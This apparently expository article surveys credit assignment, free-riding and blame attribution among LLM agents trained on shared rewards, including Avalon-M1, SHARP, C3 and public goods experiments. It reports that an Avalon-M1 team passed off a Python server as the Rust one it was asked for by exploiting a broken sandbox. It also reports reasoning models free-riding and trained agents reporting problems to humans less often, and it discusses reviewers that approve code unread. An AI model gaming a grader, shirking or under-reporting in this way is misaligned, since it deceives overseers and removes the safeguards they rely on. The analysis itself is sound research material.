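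Suppose a planner writes two plans for a problem, and a solver writes four solutions to each. Plan A leads to three right answers and plan B to one. C3 computes each plan's advantage by subtracting the other plan's success rate from its own, so plan A gets 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and plan B gets −0.5. C3 also compares the four solutions to the same plan. Under plan A, each right solution gets 1 minus the average of the other three, or +0.33, and the wrong one gets 0 − 1 = −1.

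This avoids a problem from the previous section, where every reply that followed a good plan had an average advantage of 0.8, whatever the solver wrote. In C3, replies to the same plan have an average advantage of zero. A blank reply gets no credit for the plan before it and loses credit if worked solutions succeed more often.

C3 can't get a solver that always sends a blank to start working, though. All four alternatives would be blank, so their average advantages would be zero and the solver would get no training signal. The solver has to produce a useful reply through exploration before C3 can reward it.

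With two agents, C3 can produce eight final answers to grade from 10 messages (two plans with four solutions each), while eight separate conversations require 16. The number of messages rises quickly in longer chains. If C3 tests four alternatives at every decision and continues each one four times, without reusing any results, I calculate that it needs 24 messages for two agents but 760 for ten.

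Chen and colleagues checked C3's estimates against a more precise reference, made by continuing the conversation 16 times for each alternative. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the alternatives in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. With four continuations, C3's estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room to do better. A separate model trained to predict the values had a correlation of 0.29.

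Those figures are for two agents. Chen and colleagues also split the continuations of each alternative into two halves and tested whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. For the first message in the chain, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It fell partly because the noise roughly doubled between two agents and ten, but mainly because the choice of first message hardly affected the result in the longest chain. The first agent in that chain only reads the problem, so it has little to get right or wrong.

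Chen and colleagues trained a pair of agents five times with each method. Pairs trained with C3 solved 82.8 percent of the MATH500 problems, compared with 74.5 percent for a method that uses a shared advantage and 69.3 percent for one that predicts values with a separate model. On easier school problems, C3 and the shared-advantage method both scored 93.4 percent.

Agents in these runs could write only 512 tokens. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit to 2,048 and used a partly different set of tests, C3 improved on the untrained pair by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the method that predicts values. C3 also used 37 percent fewer training tokens than that method. This comparison is weaker because it used only one trained model per method.

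Replaying also requires a way to restore the earlier situation. If an agent has cancelled a hotel booking, going back to the earlier text doesn't restore the booking. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) proves that a record of texts, actions and rewards may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or harmed. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and guarantee unbiased credit only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, or if the program can resample any random part.

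### Estimating contributions without replays

Grading can also take a lot of computation, for instance when it means running a program or having another model judge. *COSAC* avoids extra grading by fitting a statistical model to a batch of finished attempts. This model estimates how much each kind of reply tends to add to the team's score, and the method then calculates how an agent's reply affects later agents' replies.

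*COSAC* tested the methods in a simple game, giving each the same number of graded attempts. With ten agents, its own method fell short of the best possible reward by 0.102 on average, compared with 0.125 for a shared advantage and 0.273 for C3, which used many of its attempts on replays. With two agents, the shared advantage did best.

### Most worker calls made no difference

Nearly all of these results concern accuracy, noise or the speed of learning. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) comes closest to measuring idleness. In its method, called SHARP, a planner hands out subtasks to workers, and the planner and workers all use the same weights with different instructions. The training program hides one worker's part of an attempt and checks whether the final answer is still right. The worker's credit is 1 if the team needed it, −1 if the team would have done better without it, and 0 otherwise.

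The paper calls this Shapley-based, but removing one worker from the full team gives a difference reward. Workers also receive the shared reward and a reward for using their tools correctly.

The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as 0. If the planner calls one useful worker, the average is 1, but if it also calls three useless ones, the average falls to 0.25. This discourages the planner from creating workers with nothing to do, whereas Moonshot's bonus for parallel work can encourage this early in training.

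SHARP scored an average of 32.56 on four sets of research questions, compared with 30.81 for the best earlier method. The share of useful worker calls rose from 11.03 to 12.96 percent, and the share of harmful ones fell from 5.48 to 4.40 percent. So about 83 percent of the calls made no difference to the result, almost as many as before.

That doesn't mean 83 percent of the workers were idle. When the final answer is wrong anyway, hiding a worker can't lower the score, so even excellent work gets a credit of 0. If about a third of the calls belonged to successful attempts, in line with the average score, roughly 40 percent of that third were useful. Two workers that find the same fact also both count as neutral, like the two robots that pushed a light crate, although the team needed one of them.

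## An organisation of up to nine agents trained on one shared score

*Avalon-M1*, a November 2026 paper by Iliyan Zarov and colleagues at General Reasoning, trains every agent and applies one shared advantage to every token that any of them writes. It omits the extra computation that C3 and SHARP use to work out which agent deserves credit, whereas Moonshot avoided the problem by freezing its workers. The agents' team scores still rose, which is the strongest evidence so far that language models can learn to work together without individual credit.

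### An orchestrator that hires copies of itself

The model has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. It begins a task as the orchestrator, which the paper calls the CEO. The orchestrator plans the work, hires up to eight workers and writes a role for each, such as "Data Engineer". All the agents have the same weights, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen during the task. They share files and a message board, and any agent can read any other's full record. The orchestrator can fire a worker and hire a new one at any time.

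For each task, the training program runs 16 attempts and adds up the rewards that all the agents in an attempt collect. It then compares each attempt's total with the others in its group, as GRPO does. A worker that only posts "sounds good" therefore gets the same credit as its teammates. These errors in assigning credit cancel out only over many attempts.

Zarov and colleagues therefore used very large batches. Each update used 200 groups at first and up to 900 later, or 3,200 to 14,400 attempts. Those attempts covered 147 kinds of task, so even the largest batches averaged only about 100 attempts per kind. They acknowledge that long tasks, several agents and a wide mix of tasks all make the signal noisier, and that the recipe may not work for hundreds of agents.

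Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) set a precedent in StarCraft when they tested independent PPO in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a common training method that limits how much one update can change a policy. In the independent version, each agent learns separately, like the independent learners in the 2017 maze. With little tuning, independent PPO matched or beat the leading methods that learn a joint value.

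That is surprising, because independent learners did much worse than value decomposition in the maze. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that PPO may cope better with some of the changes agents face as their teammates learn. But a team can win even if some soldiers don't fight, so these team scores don't show whether any agents were idle.

### What the workers added

Zarov and colleagues trained the model for 200 updates, and its average score on 16 benchmarks it hadn't trained on rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. That average covers four set-ups, which allow no workers or up to two, four or eight, so it includes any improvement in how the model works alone. To see what the workers added, we have to compare the set-ups after training. The table gives scores in percent for six of the benchmarks. The last two columns are explained below.

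| Benchmark | No workers | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 | One agent, longer thinking | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (research) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
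| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard (software repairs) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| EdgeBench (research and engineering, up to 12 hours) | 18.5 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 18.1 | – | – |

With up to eight workers, the model scored higher than it did alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average over all 16 rose by 3.6 points. It gained most on work that divides easily. But eight workers did worse than four on the proofs, and slightly worse than a single agent on EdgeBench. Some of these differences are tiny. The drop from 27.5 to 23.5 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, which has only 51 tasks here, is two tasks.

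Two other models scored lower on 12 of the 16 benchmarks when they ran as a team with the same tools. Training evidently helped Avalon-M1 benefit from its workers, though the other models may have scored lower because they were unfamiliar with the tools.

### One agent that thinks for longer

A team of eight writes far more text than one agent, so Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. On the 11 benchmarks where the team beat the ordinary single agent, this longer run achieved about four fifths of the team's total gain.

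In this total, a surplus on one benchmark can make up for a shortfall on another. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, longer thinking added 7.0 points while the team added only 1.1. If we cap the gain from longer thinking at the team's gain on each benchmark, the share recovered falls to about two thirds. Longer thinking matched the team almost exactly on the proofs but hardly helped on BrowseComp.

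The last column of the table shows the results of eight agents working without communicating, with another copy of the model choosing one of their answers. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks with this test, the team was ahead by less than a point. It had a clearer advantage in speed: assuming fixed rates of reading and writing, it would take about a third as long as the single agent with longer thinking, and less than 60 percent as long as the separate agents.

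All of these comparisons use one model that trained mostly in teams. A model trained only to work alone might have done as well, but Zarov and colleagues didn't have enough computing power to train one on the same tasks with the same amount of computation.

*s³* includes such a comparison on a much smaller scale. It also gives every token the team's advantage but has no orchestrator or assigned roles. Models with 1.7 billion parameters searched a branching set of rooms for an exit. Six agents that had trained as a team and could send messages succeeded about seven percentage points more often than six that had trained alone. With four agents, the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Each method had only one training run.

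### Specialists or slackers?

Zarov and colleagues describe in some detail what the workers did, but not how much the score would have dropped without each of them. In software projects, lead engineers rose from about 1 percent of the orchestrators' hires early in training to 11 percent at the end. A lead makes twice as many production calls (tool calls that do the work itself) as another worker. It spends 6.5 percent of its calls on coordination, such as reading and sending messages, compared with 31 percent for the others.

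Suppose every call is either production or coordination. For every 100 calls by an ordinary worker, 69 are production, so the lead makes 138 production calls and about 10 coordination calls. In a team of one lead and seven others, the lead makes 22 percent of the workers' production calls. The other seven make 78 percent, so unlike the solver in ReMA, they are clearly not silent.

A busy agent can still contribute nothing, for example by repeating tests the lead has already run. Similarly, the 31 percent used for coordination could have gone to careful checking or to messages that changed nothing.

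The amount of code is just as hard to interpret. In long tasks, the number of lines grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of workers. The number of turns that agents took grew as N^0.80. A team with eight workers therefore writes

8^0.41 ≈ 2.3

times as much code as a team with one, but takes about 5.3 times as many turns. That is less than half as much code per turn.

This could be slack, if each new worker leaves more of the building work to the others. It could equally be specialization, because testers and reviewers write little code. In software projects, the share of building roles fell by 25.8 percentage points during training, while the share of roles that check work rose by 13.5. N also excludes the orchestrator, which can write code. If output were proportional to team size including the orchestrator, the exponent would still be about 0.73 instead of 1.

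Some of the slowdown may reflect a lack of useful work. The amount of code grew as N^0.66 in open-ended tasks but as N^0.31 in tasks with a single answer or a fixed specification. A general habit of idling should appear in both kinds of task, so this difference suggests that if agents did idle, some of that idling was efficient.

Figures for working time have a different problem because they exclude waiting. A worker can call a tool that makes it wait until a message arrives, and Zarov and colleagues don't count that time. A worker that is active for one hour, spends 15 minutes of it coordinating, and then waits for four hours has a coordination share of 25 percent. So does a worker that is active for all five hours and spends 75 minutes coordinating.

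Reviews and offers of help also became more common. The share of attempts with at least one review of a teammate's work rose from 40 to 67 percent, but the average attempt also grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours. If reviews had kept arriving at random at the same rate, the longer attempts alone would have raised the share to about 62 percent. Better evidence is that the amount of review text agents wrote and read per hour tripled.

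The share of team attempts in which a worker planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 percent to nearly 60 percent, far more than the extra time would explain. This figure includes plans and offers that may not have led to help. In one mathematics task, a reviewer found a counterexample to a teammate's lemma, and the team submitted a different proof that earned full marks. But in a chemistry task, a reviewer wrongly corrected a teammate about the size of a ring of carbon atoms.

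Some activity, such as reacting to a post, took almost no effort. The most common reaction, a thumbs-up, rose from about 0.5 to 8 per attempt. Reactions of all kinds grew as N^2.62, where N is the number of workers, so on the fitted curve a team with eight workers produces about 230 times as many as a team with one.

A stronger test would use replays. The program could go back to a moment when a worker chose to wait, make it check the lead's code instead, and let the team finish. If the score rose on average, waiting was a mistake. Chen and colleagues prefer replays to removing an agent because removal measures only the value of the agent's presence. However, each replay might take hours.

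### How the recipe discourages inaction

A deadline, as well as the shared score, pushed agents to work. Training stopped every attempt at the deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five, and counted only the rewards earned by then. Suppose a project has 60 tests to pass, and each agent can get 10 of them working per hour. Without a deadline, one agent eventually passes all 60, and a second adds nothing to the score. With a three-hour deadline, one agent passes 30 and two pass 60. The deadline turns a task that either agent could finish alone into one where each agent's work adds to the score. In a typical update, 35 to 50 percent of attempts ran until the deadline.

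Training also subtracted a penalty for each worker that the orchestrator could have hired but didn't. The penalty encourages hiring but not work, because a team can avoid it by hiring a worker and leaving it idle. Moonshot's bonus for creating workers has the same weakness. The penalty may also have produced some efficient idleness by filling teams with more workers than a task needed.

In several kinds of task where a team can lose as well as gain, Zarov and colleagues dropped attempts that scored zero from training. Suppose four teams attempt a betting task and score −4, −4, +2 and 0, where the last team never placed a bet. The average is −1.5, so the team that did nothing scored 1.5 above average, and training would reinforce its inaction. Dropping that attempt prevents this, but it doesn't affect an idle worker in a team that did earn something.

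The orchestrator can also supervise its workers. When all of them are waiting, the program wakes the orchestrator and reports how many turns each worker has taken since the orchestrator last checked. At the end, the orchestrator must review each remaining worker and score it from 0 to 10. These scores are only the orchestrator's opinion and are no substitute for a replay, but they could help researchers look for idle workers.

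The agents also began with useful skills, because Zarov and colleagues had already trained the model on 38,374 examples from another language model. All agents then used the same weights, so they shared whatever they learned. An unskilled worker was therefore much less likely to get stuck like the second player in the 2017 maze.

The paper reports one training run with all of these features, so it can't show which ones mattered. It also doesn't include a run that trained the same organisation with individual credit. The closest comparison is the simple ten-agent game in *COSAC*, where training with individual credit came only slightly closer to the best possible reward than training with a shared advantage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that an earlier method for training language models on a shared reward didn't directly address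 free-riding either.

### When each agent had its own payoff

Zarov and colleagues also took versions of the model from different points in training and tested them in games where each agent has its own payoff. In a public goods game, every agent starts with some tokens and chooses how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the agents, including those that put nothing in.

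After 50 updates, agents contributed 49 percent of their tokens. This rose to 81 percent after 100 updates, fell to 31 percent after 150, and recovered to between 50 and 53 percent by the end. From update 150 onwards, agents started generously, but in 71 percent of games nobody contributed in the last round, compared with 23 percent at update 100. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout training.

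A stag hunt tests the risk of failed coordination, which *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes from the temptation to undercontribute in a public goods game. Everyone does best if enough agents cooperate, but an agent that cooperates without enough partners gets less than one that plays safe. In the *Avalon-M1* version, six of eight agents had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed, while a hare guaranteed a smaller payoff. The share that chose the stag fell from 98 to 56 percent during training.

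In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of choosing the hare, but not self-interest. Training on a shared score apparently made them more cautious about relying on others, not more selfish. In separate tests, the agents still refused harmful actions, but in two of three scenarios they reported problems to humans less often.

### Reasoning models that kept their tokens

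Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had earlier found strong free-riding in some language models. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them. With all seven in one group, the payoff for agent i from this stage was

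(20 − cᵢ) + 1.6 × (sum of all contributions)/7,

where cᵢ is its own contribution. A contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gives it up.

Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another agent one token or take away three. The prompts didn't give the agents a goal. In the table, an agent is a free-rider in any round where it contributed five tokens or fewer.

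| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riders | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (ordinary) | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |
| o1-preview (reasoning, one run) | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning, one run) | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |

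In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. Its copies earned an average of 39.8 tokens per round, including those they received for sanctions. Each would get 40 if no one contributed anything and 52 if everyone contributed everything.

The results vary more than the paper's title suggests. At medium effort, o3-mini never counted as a free-rider, although it contributed about 10 tokens whatever the others did. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that which company developed a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's reasoning ability, size or generation did.

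Newer reasoning models also respond strongly to how others behave. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated on average 91.2 percent of the time with generous partners and 17.7 percent with exploitative ones. This resembles Avalon-M1's dependence on punishment much more than a fixed preference for free-riding.

Some models withhold help even when they would lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 private thoughts from 45 runs of such a task. OpenAI's o3 used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times, although the task involved no market. GPT-4.1-mini rarely reasoned this way but still did badly because it lacked the necessary skill.

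### Why a public goods game isn't a team reward

In the game with seven agents, contributing one more token lowers the contributor's own payoff by 0.77, so a selfish agent keeps the token. But the other six agents gain a total of 1.37, so the group gains 0.60. If training rewarded every agent with the sum of all seven payoffs, contributing the token would raise each agent's reward by 0.60.

Avalon-M1's workers trained under a reward of this second kind. They had no tokens of their own to keep, and any time they used counted against the whole team's deadline. A worker could still be idle because it had learned badly or had nothing useful to do, but idleness could not earn it a higher reward than the team got. The low contributions at update 150 and the high contributions under punishment are therefore not evidence of whether workers were slacking in their projects at the time.

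*s³* shows that the choice of reward matters. Four small language models each held one private number, and the team succeeded if any of them submitted all four numbers in order. Under the shared reward, about half of the teams early in training had a member that never sent its number. By the end, every member sent its number to everyone exactly once in about 80 percent of teams, and teams succeeded in 93 percent of tests.

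When training instead rewarded each agent only for its own list, the success rate was 13 percent. An agent's number helps only its teammates, so agents increasingly waited to read the others' numbers, and many never sent their own. In the search for an exit, individual rewards worked about as well as the shared reward, because any agent could earn the reward by reaching the exit itself.

Silence is easy to detect in the number task because one missing number spoils every other agent's list. In a software project with eight workers, one silent tester may hardly change the score, so a shared advantage would do much less to discourage the silence.

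## Who answers for the result when the team has one score

A reviewer that does nothing leaves a software team with less protection than its designer planned. Suppose a programmer makes a serious mistake in 5 percent of releases, and a competent reviewer would catch nine out of ten of those mistakes. The designer then expects one bad release in 200. If the reviewer approves everything unread, one release in 20 is bad, but the team still has a 36 percent chance of getting through its first 20 releases without a failure. A designer who looks only at the score could easily believe that the reviewer is catching mistakes, when the team is relying entirely on the programmer's care.

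The same thing can happen with a safeguard that isn't an agent. In one training task in *Avalon-M1*, teams had to write a database server in Rust. One submitted program just started a server written in Python. A sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted programs, should have prevented this, but it had never worked. Whenever it failed to start, the grading program ran the submission without it and gave no warning.

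### Contributing, causing and answering

Who contributed to a result, who caused a failure and who should answer for it are separate questions. An agent that passes off a Python server as a Rust one can raise the team's score, so by that measure it contributes. The agent and the broken sandbox together cause the fault. But engineers decided what would earn a reward, and only they could repair the grader. Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes to their training tasks and grading programs during the run.

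Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, describe accountability as having to justify one's decisions and face consequences for them. A language model can write a justification, but it is harder to make the model face consequences. When Avalon-M1's orchestrator fires a careless reviewer and hires another, the new reviewer has the same weights as the old one. The orchestrator can give it better instructions, but a lasting change in its habits requires more training, and people choose the reward used in that training.

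### How many others would have had to act differently

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an action came to being decisive. The degree of responsibility of an action for an outcome is

1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that action. An action that isn't a cause of the outcome gets 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6.

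Suppose either of two workers can finish a task alone, and both work. Each worker's effort is decisive only if the other stops, so k is 1 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the success. Now suppose either of two reviewers would have caught a bug by reading the code, but both approved it unread. Each could have prevented the failure alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

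The reviewers' degrees add up to 2 for a single bug because they aren't shares of a total. The table compares them with two contribution scores for outcomes worth one point.

| Case | Each agent's degree of responsibility | Change in score if one agent alone acts differently | Each agent's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two workers suffices, both work | 1/2 for the success | 0 | 1/2 |
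| Either of two reviewers suffices, both idle | 1 for the failure | 1 | 1/2 |
| A crate needs two robots, both idle | 1/2 for the failure | 0 | 1/2 |
| Any of ten reviewers suffices, all idle | 1 for the failure | 1 | 1/10 |

The last row matters most for accountability. An idle reviewer's Shapley share of a failure shrinks as more of its colleagues idle, but its degree of responsibility stays at 1. Shapley shares are useful for dividing a reward, where the parts should add up to the whole, but they are misleading when someone asks whether a particular reviewer could have stopped the bug.

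The degree of responsibility can also miss differences between agents, since it depends only on the smallest set of changes. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players, which we can picture as a reviewer who must report a bug and two programmers, either of whom can then fix it. If all three are idle, each has a degree of 1/2, even though the team needs the reviewer but only one of the programmers. The Shapley value assigns 2/3 of the failure to the reviewer and 1/6 to each programmer. Still, according to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), the degree of responsibility captures in a rough, qualitative way how people allocate responsibility.

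The answer also depends on what an auditor includes in the description of the case. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the description includes only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the broken bottle. If it also includes whose rock hit, Billy's degree is 0. The same applies when two workers send an orchestrator the same correct answer and the orchestrator uses whichever arrives first. The slower worker's degree of responsibility for the success is 1/2 if the auditor records only who sent the answer, and 0 if the auditor also records whose answer was used.

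Chockler and Halpern point out that a system tolerates faults well if no single component has a high degree of responsibility for its success. When two reviewers catch the same bug, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and the team would still have caught it if one of them had missed it. If one reviewer never checks, the other has a degree of 1 for every catch. An auditor who calculates these degrees for bugs the team did catch can discover the missing safeguard before a bug gets through.

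### What an agent knew, or should have known

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame. They define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected, given what it knew before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

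Under this definition, both reviewers can have a seemingly good excuse for not reading the files. Suppose 5 percent of files contain a bug, and a reviewer that reads a file always finds the bug. Each reviewer believes the other catches nine bugs in ten. Given that belief, each reviewer's blame for approving a file unread is only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. But if both act on this reasoning, neither reads anything, and 5 percent of files go out with a bug.

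The reviewer might have discovered this by checking its colleague's record. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. The doctor didn't know about them, but a lawyer could argue that a doctor should have known. If we judge the reviewer by what it would have learned from the record, its blame rises tenfold, to 0.05.

We can ask the same of the people who set the reward. A designer who rewards both reviewers for every successful release, whether or not they read the code, can foresee that training may not teach them to read it. The designer could also have tested the reviewers, who may have had no way to test themselves. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to an agent, and say that both seem necessary for moral judgments. So their formulas can help establish who could have prevented a failure and who could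 have foreseen it, but people still have to decide who should answer for it.

### Blame in a series of decisions

Triantafyllou and colleagues study teams that make many decisions in a row. They take the difference between the team's best possible score and its actual score, and ask how much of that loss to blame on each agent.

In one test, four agents move through a graph, choosing the upper or lower level at every step. The team gains a point if at least m agents choose the lower level and loses one otherwise. All four always choose the upper level. One way to assign blame is to calculate how much the team would gain if one agent alone changed to its best policy. When m is 1, any agent could have prevented the whole loss, so each is blamed for all of it and the total blame is four times the loss. When m is 2, no agent could have improved the result alone, so this method assigns no blame.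 The Shapley value always divides exactly the loss among the agents, a quarter to each.

However, an agent can sometimes increase its Shapley blame by helping the team. The table gives the team's score in an invented example with a writer and a reviewer.

| | Reviewer checks the sources | Reviewer rewrites from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Writer supplies sources | 10 | 1 |
| Writer supplies none | 0 | 1 |

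The writer never supplies any sources. If the reviewer stops looking for them and rewrites the text, the score rises from 0 to 1, but the reviewer's Shapley blame rises from 0.5 to 4.5. While it was looking for sources, it received half the blame for the 1 point that rewriting would have added. Once it rewrites, it receives half the blame for the 9 points that the team would still be missing if the writer began to supply sources. Training that penalized agents by their Shapley blame would discourage this reviewer from rewriting, even though rewriting earns the team a higher score with this writer.

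Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of assigning blame can meet four reasonable requirements at once: the blame adds up to exactly the team's loss, agents that contributed alike are blamed alike, agents that made no difference get no blame, and no agent is blamed more for a change that helps the team. Their own method assigns only part of the loss and meets the last requirement only in a weaker form.

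An auditor also has to estimate how each agent behaves from limited records. In experiments, treating such an estimate as exact typically gave an agent too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. One proposed remedy is to calculate an agent's blame under every policy consistent with the evidence and use the lowest figure. This follows the English jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. However, it leaves more of the loss unexplained, and a lazy agent may benefit from poor records.

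Measuring responsibility by counting changes creates another loophole, because an agent can seem less responsible by doing less. Suppose a reviewer could have caught a bug by running one test but skipped it. That omission has a degree of responsibility of 1. If catching the bug required three tests and the reviewer skipped them all, each omission would be decisive only if the reviewer had run the other two tests. Those two additional changes reduce each omission's degree to 1/3. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) proposes measures designed so that an agent can't lower its responsibility in this way.

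They also revise the definition of a cause, because agents react to one another. In one puzzle, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only after seeing the antidote. Standard definitions count the antidote as a cause of the person's survival, even though the assassin would not have added poison without it. When the researchers corrected for such problems in the card game Goofspiel, the total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility reached 50 to 112 percent, depending on the method, so an auditor's choice of definition can matter as much as the evidence.

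An early mistake often causes harm through teammates' later actions, as when a bug reaches users only because a reviewer approved it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates the part of an action's effect that passes through later agents' actions from the rest. This could help an auditor see how much of the harm from a programmer's mistake the reviewer could have prevented.

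### Taking a member out

The most direct way to test a team member's contribution is to replace that member with an agent that does nothing and run the task again. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for language models. The program replays the original conversation up to the absent agent's first message, then the remaining agents write new messages while the absent agent stays silent or gives a standard reply. Repeating this for every subgroup yields a Shapley value, but a team of nine agents has 512 subgroups.

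Two diligent reviewers would both look idle in this test, like the two robots that pushed a light crate, because removing either one changes nothing. The test is also less informative about a reviewer when few things go wrong. If 5 percent of releases have a fault, removing a reviewer that catches nine faults in ten would change the outcome of only 4.5 percent of releases. And if the team has learned to rely on a member's messages, removing that member may confuse the others and lower the score, even if the messages were useless.

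To find out whether idleness did any harm, an auditor has to replace the idle member with a competent agent, as in the one-line test for the warehouse robots. This would also show how many bugs the team could have avoided.

Yang and colleagues propose separate procedures for success and failure. After a success, they would use the Shapley value to divide the credit among the agents, then divide each agent's share among its messages so that redundant messages earn less. After a failure, they would locate the first error and reward later attempts to repair it. The second step is essential because an auditor who stopped at the first error would usually find the programmer who wrote the bug and miss the reviewer who let it through. Their proposal is theoretical, and they have not tested it.

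### Measuring how evenly agents contribute

A cheaper method is to count what each agent produced and see how evenly the work is spread. Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MASBench*, do this in a game where four to eight language models collect resources on a grid and deposit them in warehouses. If pᵢ is agent i's share of all the deposits and N is the number of agents, the contribution entropy is

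H = −(1/log₂ N) × (sum of pᵢ log₂ pᵢ over all agents).

H is 1 if all agents deposit equally and 0 if one agent deposits everything. Suppose four agents deposit 6, 3, 3 and 0 units. Their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. Dividing by log₂ 4, which is 2, gives H = 0.75.

The measure isn't very sensitive to one idle member in a large team. If seven of eight agents contribute equally and the eighth does nothing, H is still 0.94. Chu and colleagues also give no H score to runs in which nobody deposits anything, since these reflect a lack of progress and not an uneven division of work.

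Counting deposits also misses other kinds of help. In one game that Chu and colleagues describe, an agent was carrying four units of sand, but the only warehouse it could see had no room for them. A teammate on the other side of the map sent it the location of another warehouse. The agent travelled there and deposited the sand, which raised the team's score from 8 to 12. The measure credits all four units to the agent that carried them and none to the teammate that sent the message.

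Chu and colleagues measure fairness by how evenly agents contribute, and found that contributions were more even when agents had to send messages in a fixed format. But an even division of work isn't necessarily a good one for an auditor, since two reviewers that each approve 50 files without reading them would get a perfect evenness score of 1.

### Reading the logs, and help that nobody sees

An auditor can also read a record of what the agents did. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* proposes a standard one, with entries for creating a worker, handing over a task, sending a message, using a tool, returning a result, combining results and stopping. The paper also provides a file format that lets others replay the record.

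An auditor can search such a log for approvals by reviewers that never opened the file. This would catch the crudest cases with little effort. But a model can open a file without examining it, or write a long and convincing review that adds nothing. A log also can't show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and it usually doesn't record what an agent chose not to do.

Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, study help that the recipient can't see, such as a neighbour leaving a parking space free for you. In their experiment, two agents on a grid each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 when both doors are open. To earn that bonus, the agent that uses the key first has to drop it for its teammate. An agent sees only the nine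 squares around it, and when it finds the key, it can't tell whether its teammate has already used it.

Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning methods, including value decomposition and several others designed for teams. Agents trained with any of the nine opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random, and those trained with most of the team methods almost entirely stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help. When the researchers also told each agent what it had just done, agents trained with a plain policy-gradient method began to succeed much more often than chance, but those trained with the team methods still failed.

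The experiment studies learning, but the same helpful act would also be hard for an auditor to detect. If we replace the first agent with one that does nothing, the key stays where it was and the second agent can still open its own door, so the first agent would appear to have done nothing for its teammate. To see the help, we have to keep the first agent and change only its decision to drop the key. A complete log would record the drop, but the entry might look the same as one for any other dropped object. Teammate ratings would also miss the help, because the teammate doesn't know it received any.

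### Reviewers that approve without checking

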